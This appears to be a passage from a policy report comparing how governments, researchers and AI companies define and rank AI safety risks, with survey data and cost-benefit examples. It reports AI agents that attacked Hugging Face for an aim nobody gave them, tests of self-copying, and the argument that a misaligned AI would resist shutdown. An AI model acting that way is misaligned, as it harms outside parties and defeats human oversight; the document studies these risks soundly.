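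The other part deals with "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. The lawmakers defined this as a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on the model. The effect may be on health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A code of practice from July 2025 lists four risks to examine: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

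These duties have applied since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who ignore them. The half of the law that protects rights has moved more slowly. Its duties on high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 or later. The EU is now further along in policing frontier models than in protecting job applicants, which most people did not expect when it began drafting the law in 2021.

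The Act, Europe's main safety law, does not cover military or national security uses of AI, so it leaves out much of what Bessent means by safety.

Britain moved closer to the American usage. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. A hiring program that rejects women is therefore an AI safety issue for the EU but falls outside the British institute's remit.

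Four months later, the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network of institutes founded in Seoul is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All three names have lost the word "safety", but much of the testing has continued. In December 2025 the British institute published a report on more than 30 frontier systems, including tests of whether they could copy themselves. Those tests concern loss of control, which the institute's new name does not suggest it still studies.

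### India and lower-income countries

Many governments think the most likely harm from AI is that their citizens will not have access to it. India's November 2025 *AI Governance Guidelines* include a principle called "innovation over restraint", under which officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal. The government also subsidises access to about 38,000 AI chips for researchers and start-ups that could not otherwise afford them. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy similarly includes benefits and skills among its goals, alongside reducing risk.

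The governments of poorer countries understand the dangers. A country with few security engineers has more to fear from AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks than a rich one, and it may need AI to defend itself. But its government can do very little about how a company in California trains a model. It can help its own hospitals get computers and trained staff, so it directs its diplomacy there.

American export controls are an example of this conflict, because a measure that one government takes for safety makes access harder for others. Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are developing countries with growing data centres, and all three are on the November list. An Indonesian official may have no dispute with the United States and no plans to serve Chinese customers, but still has to worry about getting a licence.

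### What governments signed at the summits

The declarations from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi show how governments combined these aims when they had to agree on a text.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concerns | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation, loss of control | Digital divides, concentrated markets, unreliable information, energy use | Unequal access to AI, lack of skills, energy use, security in general terms |
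| Request to signatories | Study the risks together, adopt national policies based on risk, keep meeting | Widen access, support AI in the public interest, study effects on work and energy | Join voluntary schemes to share tools, skills and research |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China |
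| Notable refusals | None among the countries present | United States and Britain | None among the main AI powers |

The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. It also mentions fairness, privacy and development, but it focuses on the danger from frontier AI. The Paris statement refers to the earlier summits' work on safety and gives most of its space to access, jobs and the environment. The New Delhi text calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and praises voluntary measures led by industry. It has no warning as stark as the one in the Bletchley Declaration, although AI systems had become far more capable by then.

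The two governments that refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, the United States and Britain, had nearly opposite reasons. The Americans thought the summit focused too much on rules. Vice-President JD Vance told it that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and he warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British wanted more on national security, one of the hardest risks. A spokesperson complained that the text did not deal with it adequately and was too vague about global governance.

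A year later, the same American administration signed in New Delhi. It still opposed global governance, which Kratsios rejected outright at that summit too, but the New Delhi text contained less for him to object to because it emphasises voluntary cooperation and creates no regulator.

Governments may be more willing to sign texts that require less of them, but the number of signatories alone cannot prove this, because Britain invited only a small group to Bletchley while India invited most of the world. The American decisions are better evidence because the same administration was responding to two different texts. They suggest that New Delhi's long list of signatories reflects how little the text constrains anyone at least as much as agreement about AI.

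### How ready governments are

Qiao and colleagues tried to measure what governments have prepared, rather than what declarations they are willing to sign. Their assessment covers 24 countries and uses 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. One indicator, for example, is whether a country has rules for reporting AI incidents. For each indicator, they used public information available by 31 August 2026 to place a country in one of five tiers, which run from S (highest) through A, B and C to D (lowest). A country in S or A has what they call "relatively stable arrangements".

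| Dimension | What it covers | Share of countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | Laws, regulators, resources, standards | About two-thirds for setting and updating standards |
| Technical safety and evaluation | Research, testing, limits on deployment | About one-fifth for reducing risks and controlling deployment |
| Verification and compliance | Disclosure, outside checks, incident reports | About one-quarter for incident reporting |
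| Monitoring, early warning and response | Spotting risks and handling emergencies | About two-thirds for spotting risks, 40% for responding |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | Responsibility for agents, open models and supply chains | About one-quarter for settling who is responsible |
| Coordination and capacity building | International bodies, cross-border warnings, training | Over half for joining international bodies, under 30% for cross-border warnings and exercises |

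Governments do seem to have found it easier to write standards and join international bodies than to control a risky system or deal with an emergency. The last row shows that warning another country about an AI incident, and practising for it, are among the things that governments in this sample are least prepared to do. This bears directly on the channel that Washington and Beijing promised each other in September.

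High-income countries did better overall than the others, but the comparison is unreliable for the poorest countries because the sample includes so few of them. It has 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and only three from the two poorer groups together. In a dimension with four indicators, those three countries account for just 12 judgements, so moving one country up or down a tier on one indicator can change the group's result by eight percentage points. The same change moves the high-income group's result by about two points. Small differences between indicators also mean very little, since a quarter of the sample is six countries and 29% is seven.

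A larger weakness is that the assessment relies on published documents. A government can get credit for publishing an emergency plan that nobody has tried to carry out, while one with a secret but well-rehearsed plan may get none. In the terms used earlier, the assessment comes closer to measuring output than behaviour change. It also leaves out military AI and counts each country equally, although a missing incident rule matters far more in the United States or China, where the frontier companies are, than in a country without such companies.

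The authors state that the results are not a ranking and do not represent any country's position, but their affiliations are useful context. The assessment comes from a programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a yearly event hosted by Chinese internet regulators. One of the three leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at Cambridge, and the contributors include the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French safety group. But the drafting team worked at Chinese institutions, and Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu also contributed.

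Two of the leaders, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, had already taken a side on some of the questions that divide governments. In the programme's previous report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), they proposed a system centred on the United Nations and criticised export controls as zero-sum thinking that can harm the country imposing them. That view may have influenced what the new assessment measures. One dimension rewards international cooperation, including the supply of "public goods" to other countries, so a government that considers global governance a mistake will lose marks for following its own policy.

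No indicator is specifically about keeping advanced chips from a rival, which Washington considers a large part of safety. Nor is any specifically about fundamental rights or limits on a government's own use of AI, which many Europeans would have put near the top. The choice of indicators therefore defines safety in a way that is closer to Beijing's view than to Washington's or Brussels'. There is little sign, however, that the Chinese-led group bent the results to suit that definition. It found that rich countries were the best prepared, which it had no obvious reason to invent.

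### Do governments disagree about the risk, or fear losing ground?

Governments may differ on AI safety because they hold different beliefs about the danger. Or they may hold similar beliefs, but each fears that acting on them would give the other side an advantage. Better scientific evidence might change a mistaken belief, but it would do little to persuade a government that already accepts the evidence and is afraid of falling behind.

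A simple calculation shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. If a government is considering a limit on its own companies, *b* is the harm it expects the limit to avoid, *c* is the cost at home, and *g* is the advantage a rival gains by not adopting the same limit. Adopting the limit alone is worthwhile if *b* is greater than *c* + *g*, but if the rival adopts it too, *b* only has to be greater than *c*.

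Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 3 and *g* is 6. An unconcerned government, which puts *b* at 2, will refuse to act either alone or jointly. A frightened government, which puts *b* at 5, will refuse to act alone, because 5 is less than *c* + *g*, which is 9, but will agree to act jointly, because 5 is more than *c*. Until someone makes a joint offer, both governments refuse, and an observer can't tell them apart.

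Even a joint offer may not separate them if the rival might cheat. If the rival cheats with probability *p*, the frightened government has to compare *b* with *c* + *pg*. If it thinks cheating is as likely as not, the total is 3 + 3 = 6, and it refuses. If it puts the chance at one in five, the total is 4.2, and it accepts. So a government that is quite worried about AI may still turn down a fair offer because it doubts the other side's honesty.

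The leaders' statements mostly support the second explanation. Trump warned that efforts to regulate AI would help China, according to ABC News. But a leader who simply thinks the danger is small also has good reason to mention China, because it is a more persuasive argument than indifference. At Shenzhen, Trump rejected global rules that would presumably have bound China too, and he attached no condition about China to his opposition. A president who feared AI but feared Beijing more might have said he would accept strict rules once China did.

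That suggests, but doesn't prove, that fear of the other side's gain isn't the whole explanation. Trump may expect China to break any rules it agrees to. He also belongs to a political movement that dislikes international bodies on principle.

A government's sacrifices are better evidence of what it considers dangerous than its speeches are. To keep its lead, the United States has made Nvidia give up many sales to China. The Chinese government wants to control what its citizens see and hear, and it has imposed content and labelling rules on its own companies without waiting for any other country to do the same. Each government will evidently make sacrifices to prevent something it considers a real danger, but neither has given up much to limit the capabilities of its own frontier models, as both explanations predict.

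Military AI is probably a weak test of the second explanation. Keeping a human involved in a major decision gives neither side much of an advantage, so *g* is small in the notation above and the second explanation predicts agreement. Bessent did announce an agreement, adding that it had "nothing to do with competition". But neither government was known to be planning to let a machine start a war, so signing probably required them to give up little, and an unconcerned government would also have signed.

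Open-weight models provide somewhat better evidence. In September 2026 Bessent said the United States needed to develop more of them to counter China. He was responding to Chinese success in the market, and his argument was not about whether releasing a powerful model is safe. If Chinese developers took the lead and then kept their best models closed, that would suggest Beijing's enthusiasm for openness also depends on its position in the race.

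A requirement to report incidents at home would make it easier to tell the explanations apart. Suppose each government required its developers to tell it within a day when their AI agents broke into someone else's computers. The rule would barely slow anyone down and would give rivals almost nothing, so fear of losing ground would be a poor excuse for refusing. In the readiness assessment, only about a quarter of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for reporting incidents. Most of the others have no lead in AI to protect, which suggests that they either do not consider reporting urgent or lack the staff to do it.

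Neither explanation fits India or the European Union very well. An Indian minister could accept a British scientist's estimate of the risk and still put access to AI first, because delays in using AI for medicine or education would harm India more than Britain. Fear of Chinese software does not explain why European lawmakers regulated hiring software. In these cases, governments may agree on the probabilities and still disagree about which losses matter most, and neither new evidence nor a rival's promise of restraint would change that.

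Washington and Beijing seem to be held back from cooperating more by fear of the other side's gain than by disbelief in AI's risks. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the September summit that Trump and Xi needed only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. By November both had more or less done so, and the chip controls had tightened. That is roughly what one would expect if neither government needed convincing about the risks.

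The same fear also makes governments less likely to believe each other's warnings. Chen Xia thinks the United States is using the talks to write global rules that would keep other nations at a permanent disadvantage. Trump thinks regulation would let China win the AI race. A Chinese official who shares Chen's view will discount the next American report of a dangerous model, just as Chinese officials, according to Lizzi Lee, at first took Mythos for hype. Two governments that began with similar beliefs about AI could come to disagree because each had stopped trusting the other's evidence.

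## What researchers disagree about when they rank risks

A government that distrusts its rival's evidence can turn to researchers, many of whom work for neither side and publish their reasoning. But researchers also disagree about which risks to address first. Some would start by making sure machines cannot escape human control, while others would start with fraud, lost jobs or the power of a few large companies. More research could settle some of these disputes, but not all.

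### Four kinds of disagreement

Factual disagreements are about how likely a harm is and how soon it could happen. If two researchers disagree about whether an AI agent will be able to run undetected for a month by 2030, they can wait until 2030 and find out.

Disagreements about values concern whose losses count, and how much. One researcher may care as much about people born in the next century as about people alive today, and so consider human extinction far worse than any other disaster. Another may think a woman wrongly rejected by a hiring program has a stronger claim to help than people who may never exist. These two could agree on every probability and still rank the risks in opposite orders.

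People who agree about a risk may still disagree about strategy. For example, two people may both expect AI to make cyberattacks much worse, but one may want to keep the strongest models from the public while the other wants to give every defender access to them. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face came to the second view after the July attack.

Researchers also disagree about whom to trust. Outsiders can rarely check what a company says about its unreleased models. A researcher who thinks the company exaggerates to impress investors will discount its warnings, and may end up less worried than a colleague who has read the same reports.

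Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, noticed a similar division among the experts they surveyed. The experts' disagreement about who is most exposed to a risk was largely factual, while their disagreement about who is responsible for preventing it was largely about values. Better data cannot determine, for example, how much a company that rents out computers is to blame for what its customers' agents do.

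### What the largest surveys asked

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks from AI. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm of another kind, such as damage to democracy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new precautions. Among the five risks they rated most severe, that chance ranged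 from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", which include AI systems' abilities to deceive people, design weapons and copy themselves.

Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, says in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks of this size intolerable. The comparison is a little misleading, because the study's threshold for a catastrophe is lower than the word suggests. A loss of $100 billion qualifies, which is less than 0.1% of annual world output. Americans alone reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Several bad years of AI-assisted fraud around the world could therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

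The participants are also likely to be more worried about AI risk than AI experts in general. The team could trace 826 of its invitations, and only 20% of the people who received them completed the survey. Other participants came through a public form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually concerned about it. They also acknowledge that 79% of their sample came from Europe or North America.

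The other large source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. The institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

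LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, used a much higher threshold for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the medians, but not the spread between experts or a response rate.

| | Delphi study | LEAP, ninth survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September to November 2025 | May and June 2026 |
| Experts | Specialists in AI risk | Computer scientists, economists, industry and policy experts |
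| Meaning of "catastrophe" | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm to society | AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of the people alive within five years |
| Chance by 2030 | Mean of 12.8% to 21.5% for each of the five most severe risks | Median of 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid |
| Chance by 2100 | Not asked | Median of 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

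Ten percent of the world's population is more than 800 million people, so LEAP's smaller numbers do not show that its members are less worried. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. A politician could quote either 1% or 62% from the same experts, depending on the question.

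The wording of a question can mislead the people who asked it. In 2025 LEAP asked its members to predict how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030: slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues first reported the answers as if they were the experts' own probabilities, with 23% for rapid progress. But an expert may expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" without thinking that rapid progress has a one-in-four chance of happening. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its account after a reader objected.

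Estimates of how soon very capable AI will arrive have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100, with 2050 as the median date if it does. But it uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform nine out of ten professionals on almost all the non-physical work in every occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a human.

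Experts answered all these questions before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. The figures therefore can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

### What a median hides

Suppose that two panels of five experts estimate the chance of a disaster. On the first panel, everyone says 5%. On the second, the answers are 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 90%. Both panels have a median of 5%, even though the second is deeply divided. The second panel's mean is 31%, which none of its members gave. A minister who saw only the medians would treat the two panels alike, but the sensible response to the second is to ask the person who said 90% what they know.

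A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on how the survey asked about extinction, put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more, at least twice the median.

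Well-known researchers are even further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects public estimates ranging from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). Some meant extinction and others a permanent loss of human power, so differing definitions may explain part of the gap, but they could hardly explain all of it.

In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues separated the uncertainty within each expert's answers from the disagreement between experts, and found that each accounted for about half of the variation. For example, a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in more than half of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than a tenth. The median answer would poorly represent both groups.

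A ranking also hides disagreement. In the Delphi study, dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all tied at 3.49 on a five-point scale of severity, while false information came fifth with 3.44. That gap of 0.05 is too small to base a budget on. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 26.8% of the experts chose it.

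The order also changed when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers fell from 16.6% to 7%. For environmental harm it was still 12%, the same as for dangerous capabilities. Someone who wants to work on the largest danger would choose differently from someone who wants to work where precautions do the most good, even if both accepted the study's figures.

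Qiao and colleagues ranked risks by how much harm each is already doing. They put crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems at the top. They think the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are not understood well enough, but they still want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. Their ranking is compatible with much of the Delphi study, since a risk can be very severe without being the most pressing one today.

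### Whose forecasts deserve trust

One way to investigate which experts are right is to check their earlier predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from 169 specialists and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, giving them four months and some incentive to persuade one another. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group persuaded the other much. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to support their existing views, particularly about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

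Some of the short-term predictions can now be checked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across four such tests of AI progress, the superforecasters had given what happened an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists.

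This is some reason to listen to the specialists about the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to accept their view of the danger, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the subjects in the tournament. People with better short-term records also did not hold systematically different views about extinction.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts of how well AI would do on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. But predicting test results is different from predicting whether people can control a very capable system.

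Estimates of risk also depend on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people who had attended a summit on existential security gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would die out or permanently lose power by 2100. A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders* pointed out that researchers who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit. The audience at a public event at Harvard was more worried, with a median of about 50% before the discussion began. A government that appoints its advisers from only one of these groups therefore partly determines the advice it will get.

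### Three views of what should come first

Some researchers think the danger of people losing control of superintelligence outweighs all others. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at every kind of intellectual work. Companies are trying to build it, and may succeed quickly if AI takes over the research. Nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system has the goals its developers intended. A system with almost any other goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards. If it were much more capable than people, it would probably stop them from switching it off, and they could not then correct the mistake.

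Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. People who hold this view can rank extinction first without thinking that fraud or unemployment is trivial, because societies can recover from those harms but not from extinction.

The argument has about four steps: companies build such a system, it has the wrong goals, it resists control, and people fail to stop it. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a total probability of about 6%. Someone who gives each step 90% gets about 66%. Fairly modest disagreements about the steps can therefore produce much larger ones about the conclusion, which may explain some of the spread in the surveys.

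The July incident supports part of the argument, because agents attacked an outside company to pursue an aim that nobody had given them. It is much weaker evidence for the argument's last step, because the incident fell short of a loss of control. Some people who expect superintelligence also see great dangers other than a takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists takeover alongside extreme concentrations of power, highly destructive technologies and several other challenges.

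Other researchers want to begin with the harm AI is doing now. They point out that the victims of fraud, discrimination and invasive surveillance already exist, and that governments can protect them with tools such as liability, labour and competition law. In their view, speculation about superintelligence draws attention away from these people and helps the companies responsible for the harm. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) calls the belief that AGI is about to arrive a "mythology" that biases many other debates. If people think a machine that will transform everything is only months away, rules for hiring software seem trivial to them and any delay seems like surrender to a competitor.

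In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) also objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. This objection is a reasonable ground for checking their claims, but people with selfish motives may still be telling the truth. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that the heads of AI companies may have self-serving reasons for supporting a slowdown, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who doesn't run an AI company, has similar fears.

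Researchers also sometimes draw too sharp a line between present harms and catastrophes. In the Delphi study, the concentration of power and wealth was among the five most severe risks, with an estimated 18% chance of a catastrophe by 2030. A person could work on this risk because of what large companies are doing today, or because of what they might do with much stronger AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but they think the pace will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by the technology. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to test it, train its doctors and settle who is liable for mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan developed the idea earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), where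 they compared AI with electricity and the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that governments need a broad set of defences, and that alignment, which means giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, is only one of them. They consider resilience the most neglected and want to make it central. Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as when a bank restores its records after an attack. They also want to reform institutions, which they regard as a source of stability during rapid change.

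One difficulty is that institutions mostly slow down people who follow the rules. A criminal gang does not need a hospital's approval, and the agents in July moved from asking for help to attacking another company in three days. AI companies can also adopt their own systems much faster than a hospital can, which matters if the fear is recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues do not dismiss this possibility and want better evidence about it. The July attack also partly supports their case for resilience, because OpenAI had failed to contain its agents and the harm depended partly on how well Hugging Face could defend itself.

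These camps can sometimes agree on policy. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems rapidly automate AI research and become superintelligent. Kapoor and the *AI 2027* researchers disagree about how likely that is, but *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) describes measures they both support, including independent audits, more openness from developers and no unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

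### What researchers have agreed on

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. The participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Chinese and American academics, and officials from several governments' safety institutes. According to *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a committee of eight prominent researchers, among them Bengio and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, wrote a draft from existing reviews and research agendas. The other participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the draft to reflect points of broad agreement.

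The resulting text covers three areas of technical research. Risk assessment means measuring what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. Development means building systems that behave as their designers intend. Control means monitoring systems after they are built and intervening when something goes wrong. The text deals mainly with general-purpose AI and leaves out policy research, although it acknowledges that technical solutions are not enough.

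Some AI safety research is easier to share than other AI research because it gives competitors little advantage. *The Singapore Consensus* compares it with the way Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety while competing for customers. A method for testing whether an AI agent will leave its sandbox would be useful to both American and Chinese companies.

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries updated the list after a second meeting in May 2026. They made resilience a fourth main area because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also added detailed advice on managing AI agents and set out urgent research on subjects including cyberattacks, biological weapons, child abuse images and users' mental health. They described the updated list as an agreement about technical research, not a policy document.

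The Singapore lists build on the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence and is chaired by Bengio. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report says. Thirty-three governments backed the first edition, in January 2025. The second, in February 2026, again groups the risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It covers only general-purpose AI, so it leaves out most of the older hiring software that worries European lawmakers. The writers make no policy recommendations. They report that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is.

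It is impressive that competitors and rival countries produced these documents. But the agreement is narrower than you might expect from the number of contributors, because the same people often take part. Stephen Casper and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, contributed to both the 2025 Singapore text and the Delphi study. Most participants in Singapore already worked on AI safety, and someone who thinks the subject distracts from workers' rights would have had little reason to attend.

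### Whether a list of topics is a list of priorities

People agree on a priority only if they agree on what they would give up for it, which the Singapore texts do not require. A researcher who studies racial bias and one who studies biological weapons can both support "better evaluations", each hoping the money will go to their own field. If a government could fund only one field, both researchers could still say they were following the list.

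The updated list identifies the most urgent work within each subject, but it does not rank child safety against loss of control. Ranking them would probably have ended the agreement among the contributors, because they would have had to compare very different victims and very uncertain probabilities.

The lists are still useful. Before 2026, resilience was a topic within another area, and making it a main area may help researchers get funding for it. A government can also use a shared list to see which projects are unlikely to anger its rivals. But a minister with a fixed budget needs to know whether a safer system is worth a slower economy or a later cure, and can't learn that from an agreed list of research topics.

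### When a delay is worth its cost

Calls to pause or slow AI development involve exactly this kind of trade-off. Suppose that delaying a new AI system costs society 1 unit of welfare, and that releasing it immediately might cause a disaster costing 100 units. The delay gives researchers time to find faults and so cuts the chance of the disaster by a fifth. All these figures are invented. The expected harm that the delay avoids is

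chance of disaster × share of that chance removed × size of disaster

and the delay is worthwhile if this is more than it costs.

| Chance of disaster | Cost of delay | Expected harm avoided | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.2 | No |
| 20% | 1 | 0.20 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 | Yes |
| 20% | 5 | 0.20 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 | No |

If the harm from the delay is 1, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 5%. If the harm is 5, the chance has to be above 25%. The median in the 2023 survey was also 5%. A government that knew only the median might conclude that researchers would be indifferent to the delay, when many would firmly support or oppose it.

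If one person thinks the chance of an AI disaster is 1% and another thinks it is 20%, they disagree about a fact, and evidence could bring them closer together. Researchers can test whether AI agents try to avoid being shut down, or whether they behave differently when they think nobody is watching. Such tests would not measure the chance of a disaster directly, but repeated bad results should lead the first person to raise their estimate, and repeated good results should lead the second to lower theirs.

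How much harm the delay would do is also partly a factual question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts thought rapid progress could prevent over a million deaths from disease and add ten years to life expectancy. If a delay postpones such benefits, the harm could be closer to 5 than to 1. Medical researchers could improve the estimate by studying how much AI is speeding up drug discovery.

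No experiment can establish how bad the disaster would be compared with the benefits lost to delay. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born might put extinction at 10,000 units of harm instead of 100. Even at a 1% chance of extinction, the delay would then avoid 20 units of expected harm and be worthwhile under either estimate of the lost benefits. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could accept the 1% and every other fact and still oppose the delay.

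A dispute about strategy would change the estimate that a delay removes one-fifth of the danger. If a rival company releases a similar system during the delay, the delay may remove only a fiftieth. At a 20% chance of disaster, it would then avoid 0.4 units of harm, less than the 1 unit lost by delaying. Evidence could help settle this dispute, because a company that delays a release can publish what it found and fixed in the meantime, and others can see what its competitors did.

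Distrust can affect all the factual estimates. A company's report that it found a dangerous fault will not persuade someone who thinks the company wants publicity. Independent investigators with access to the system could reduce this distrust, as METR and Redwood Research did to some extent after the July attack, but they would not help resolve a dispute about how much future generations matter.

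Some disagreements do not need settling. Two experts who put the chance of disaster at 30% and 60% should both support the delay at either cost. But if the delay costs 1, an expert who says 4% should oppose it and one who says 6% should support it, even though their estimates are much closer.

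## What AI companies ask governments to do

Companies that build frontier AI must decide with every new model whether to delay its release, and a company that delays alone may lose customers to a rival. In July 2026, more than a thousand of their employees asked the US government for help with this problem. Two months later, the leaders of five of these companies and of the chip maker Nvidia signed a safety accord with President Trump. The employees had wanted an international effort, but the accord covers only American companies.

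### The Pacing the Frontier statement

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Its signatories think companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

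The signatories do not explain what these tools are. One might let American and Chinese inspectors check how much computing power the other country's companies use for training. Another might be a procedure for deciding when to slow down. The signatories do not ask for a pause, and they do not say what level of capability should trigger a slowdown or when the tools should exist. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause". They want to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

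The request is so open-ended that the government could fund a few research projects and claim to have done what the signatories asked.

The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. The number passed 1,200 the next day and later reached at least 1,386. Of the first-day signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, leaving 18 from elsewhere. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so its 191 signatures are weak evidence of opinion there. Senior leaders also signed, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

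### Why they signed

About 6% of the first day's signatories added a public comment. The commenters may not be typical of all signatories, but they clearly signed for different reasons, and some want incompatible things.

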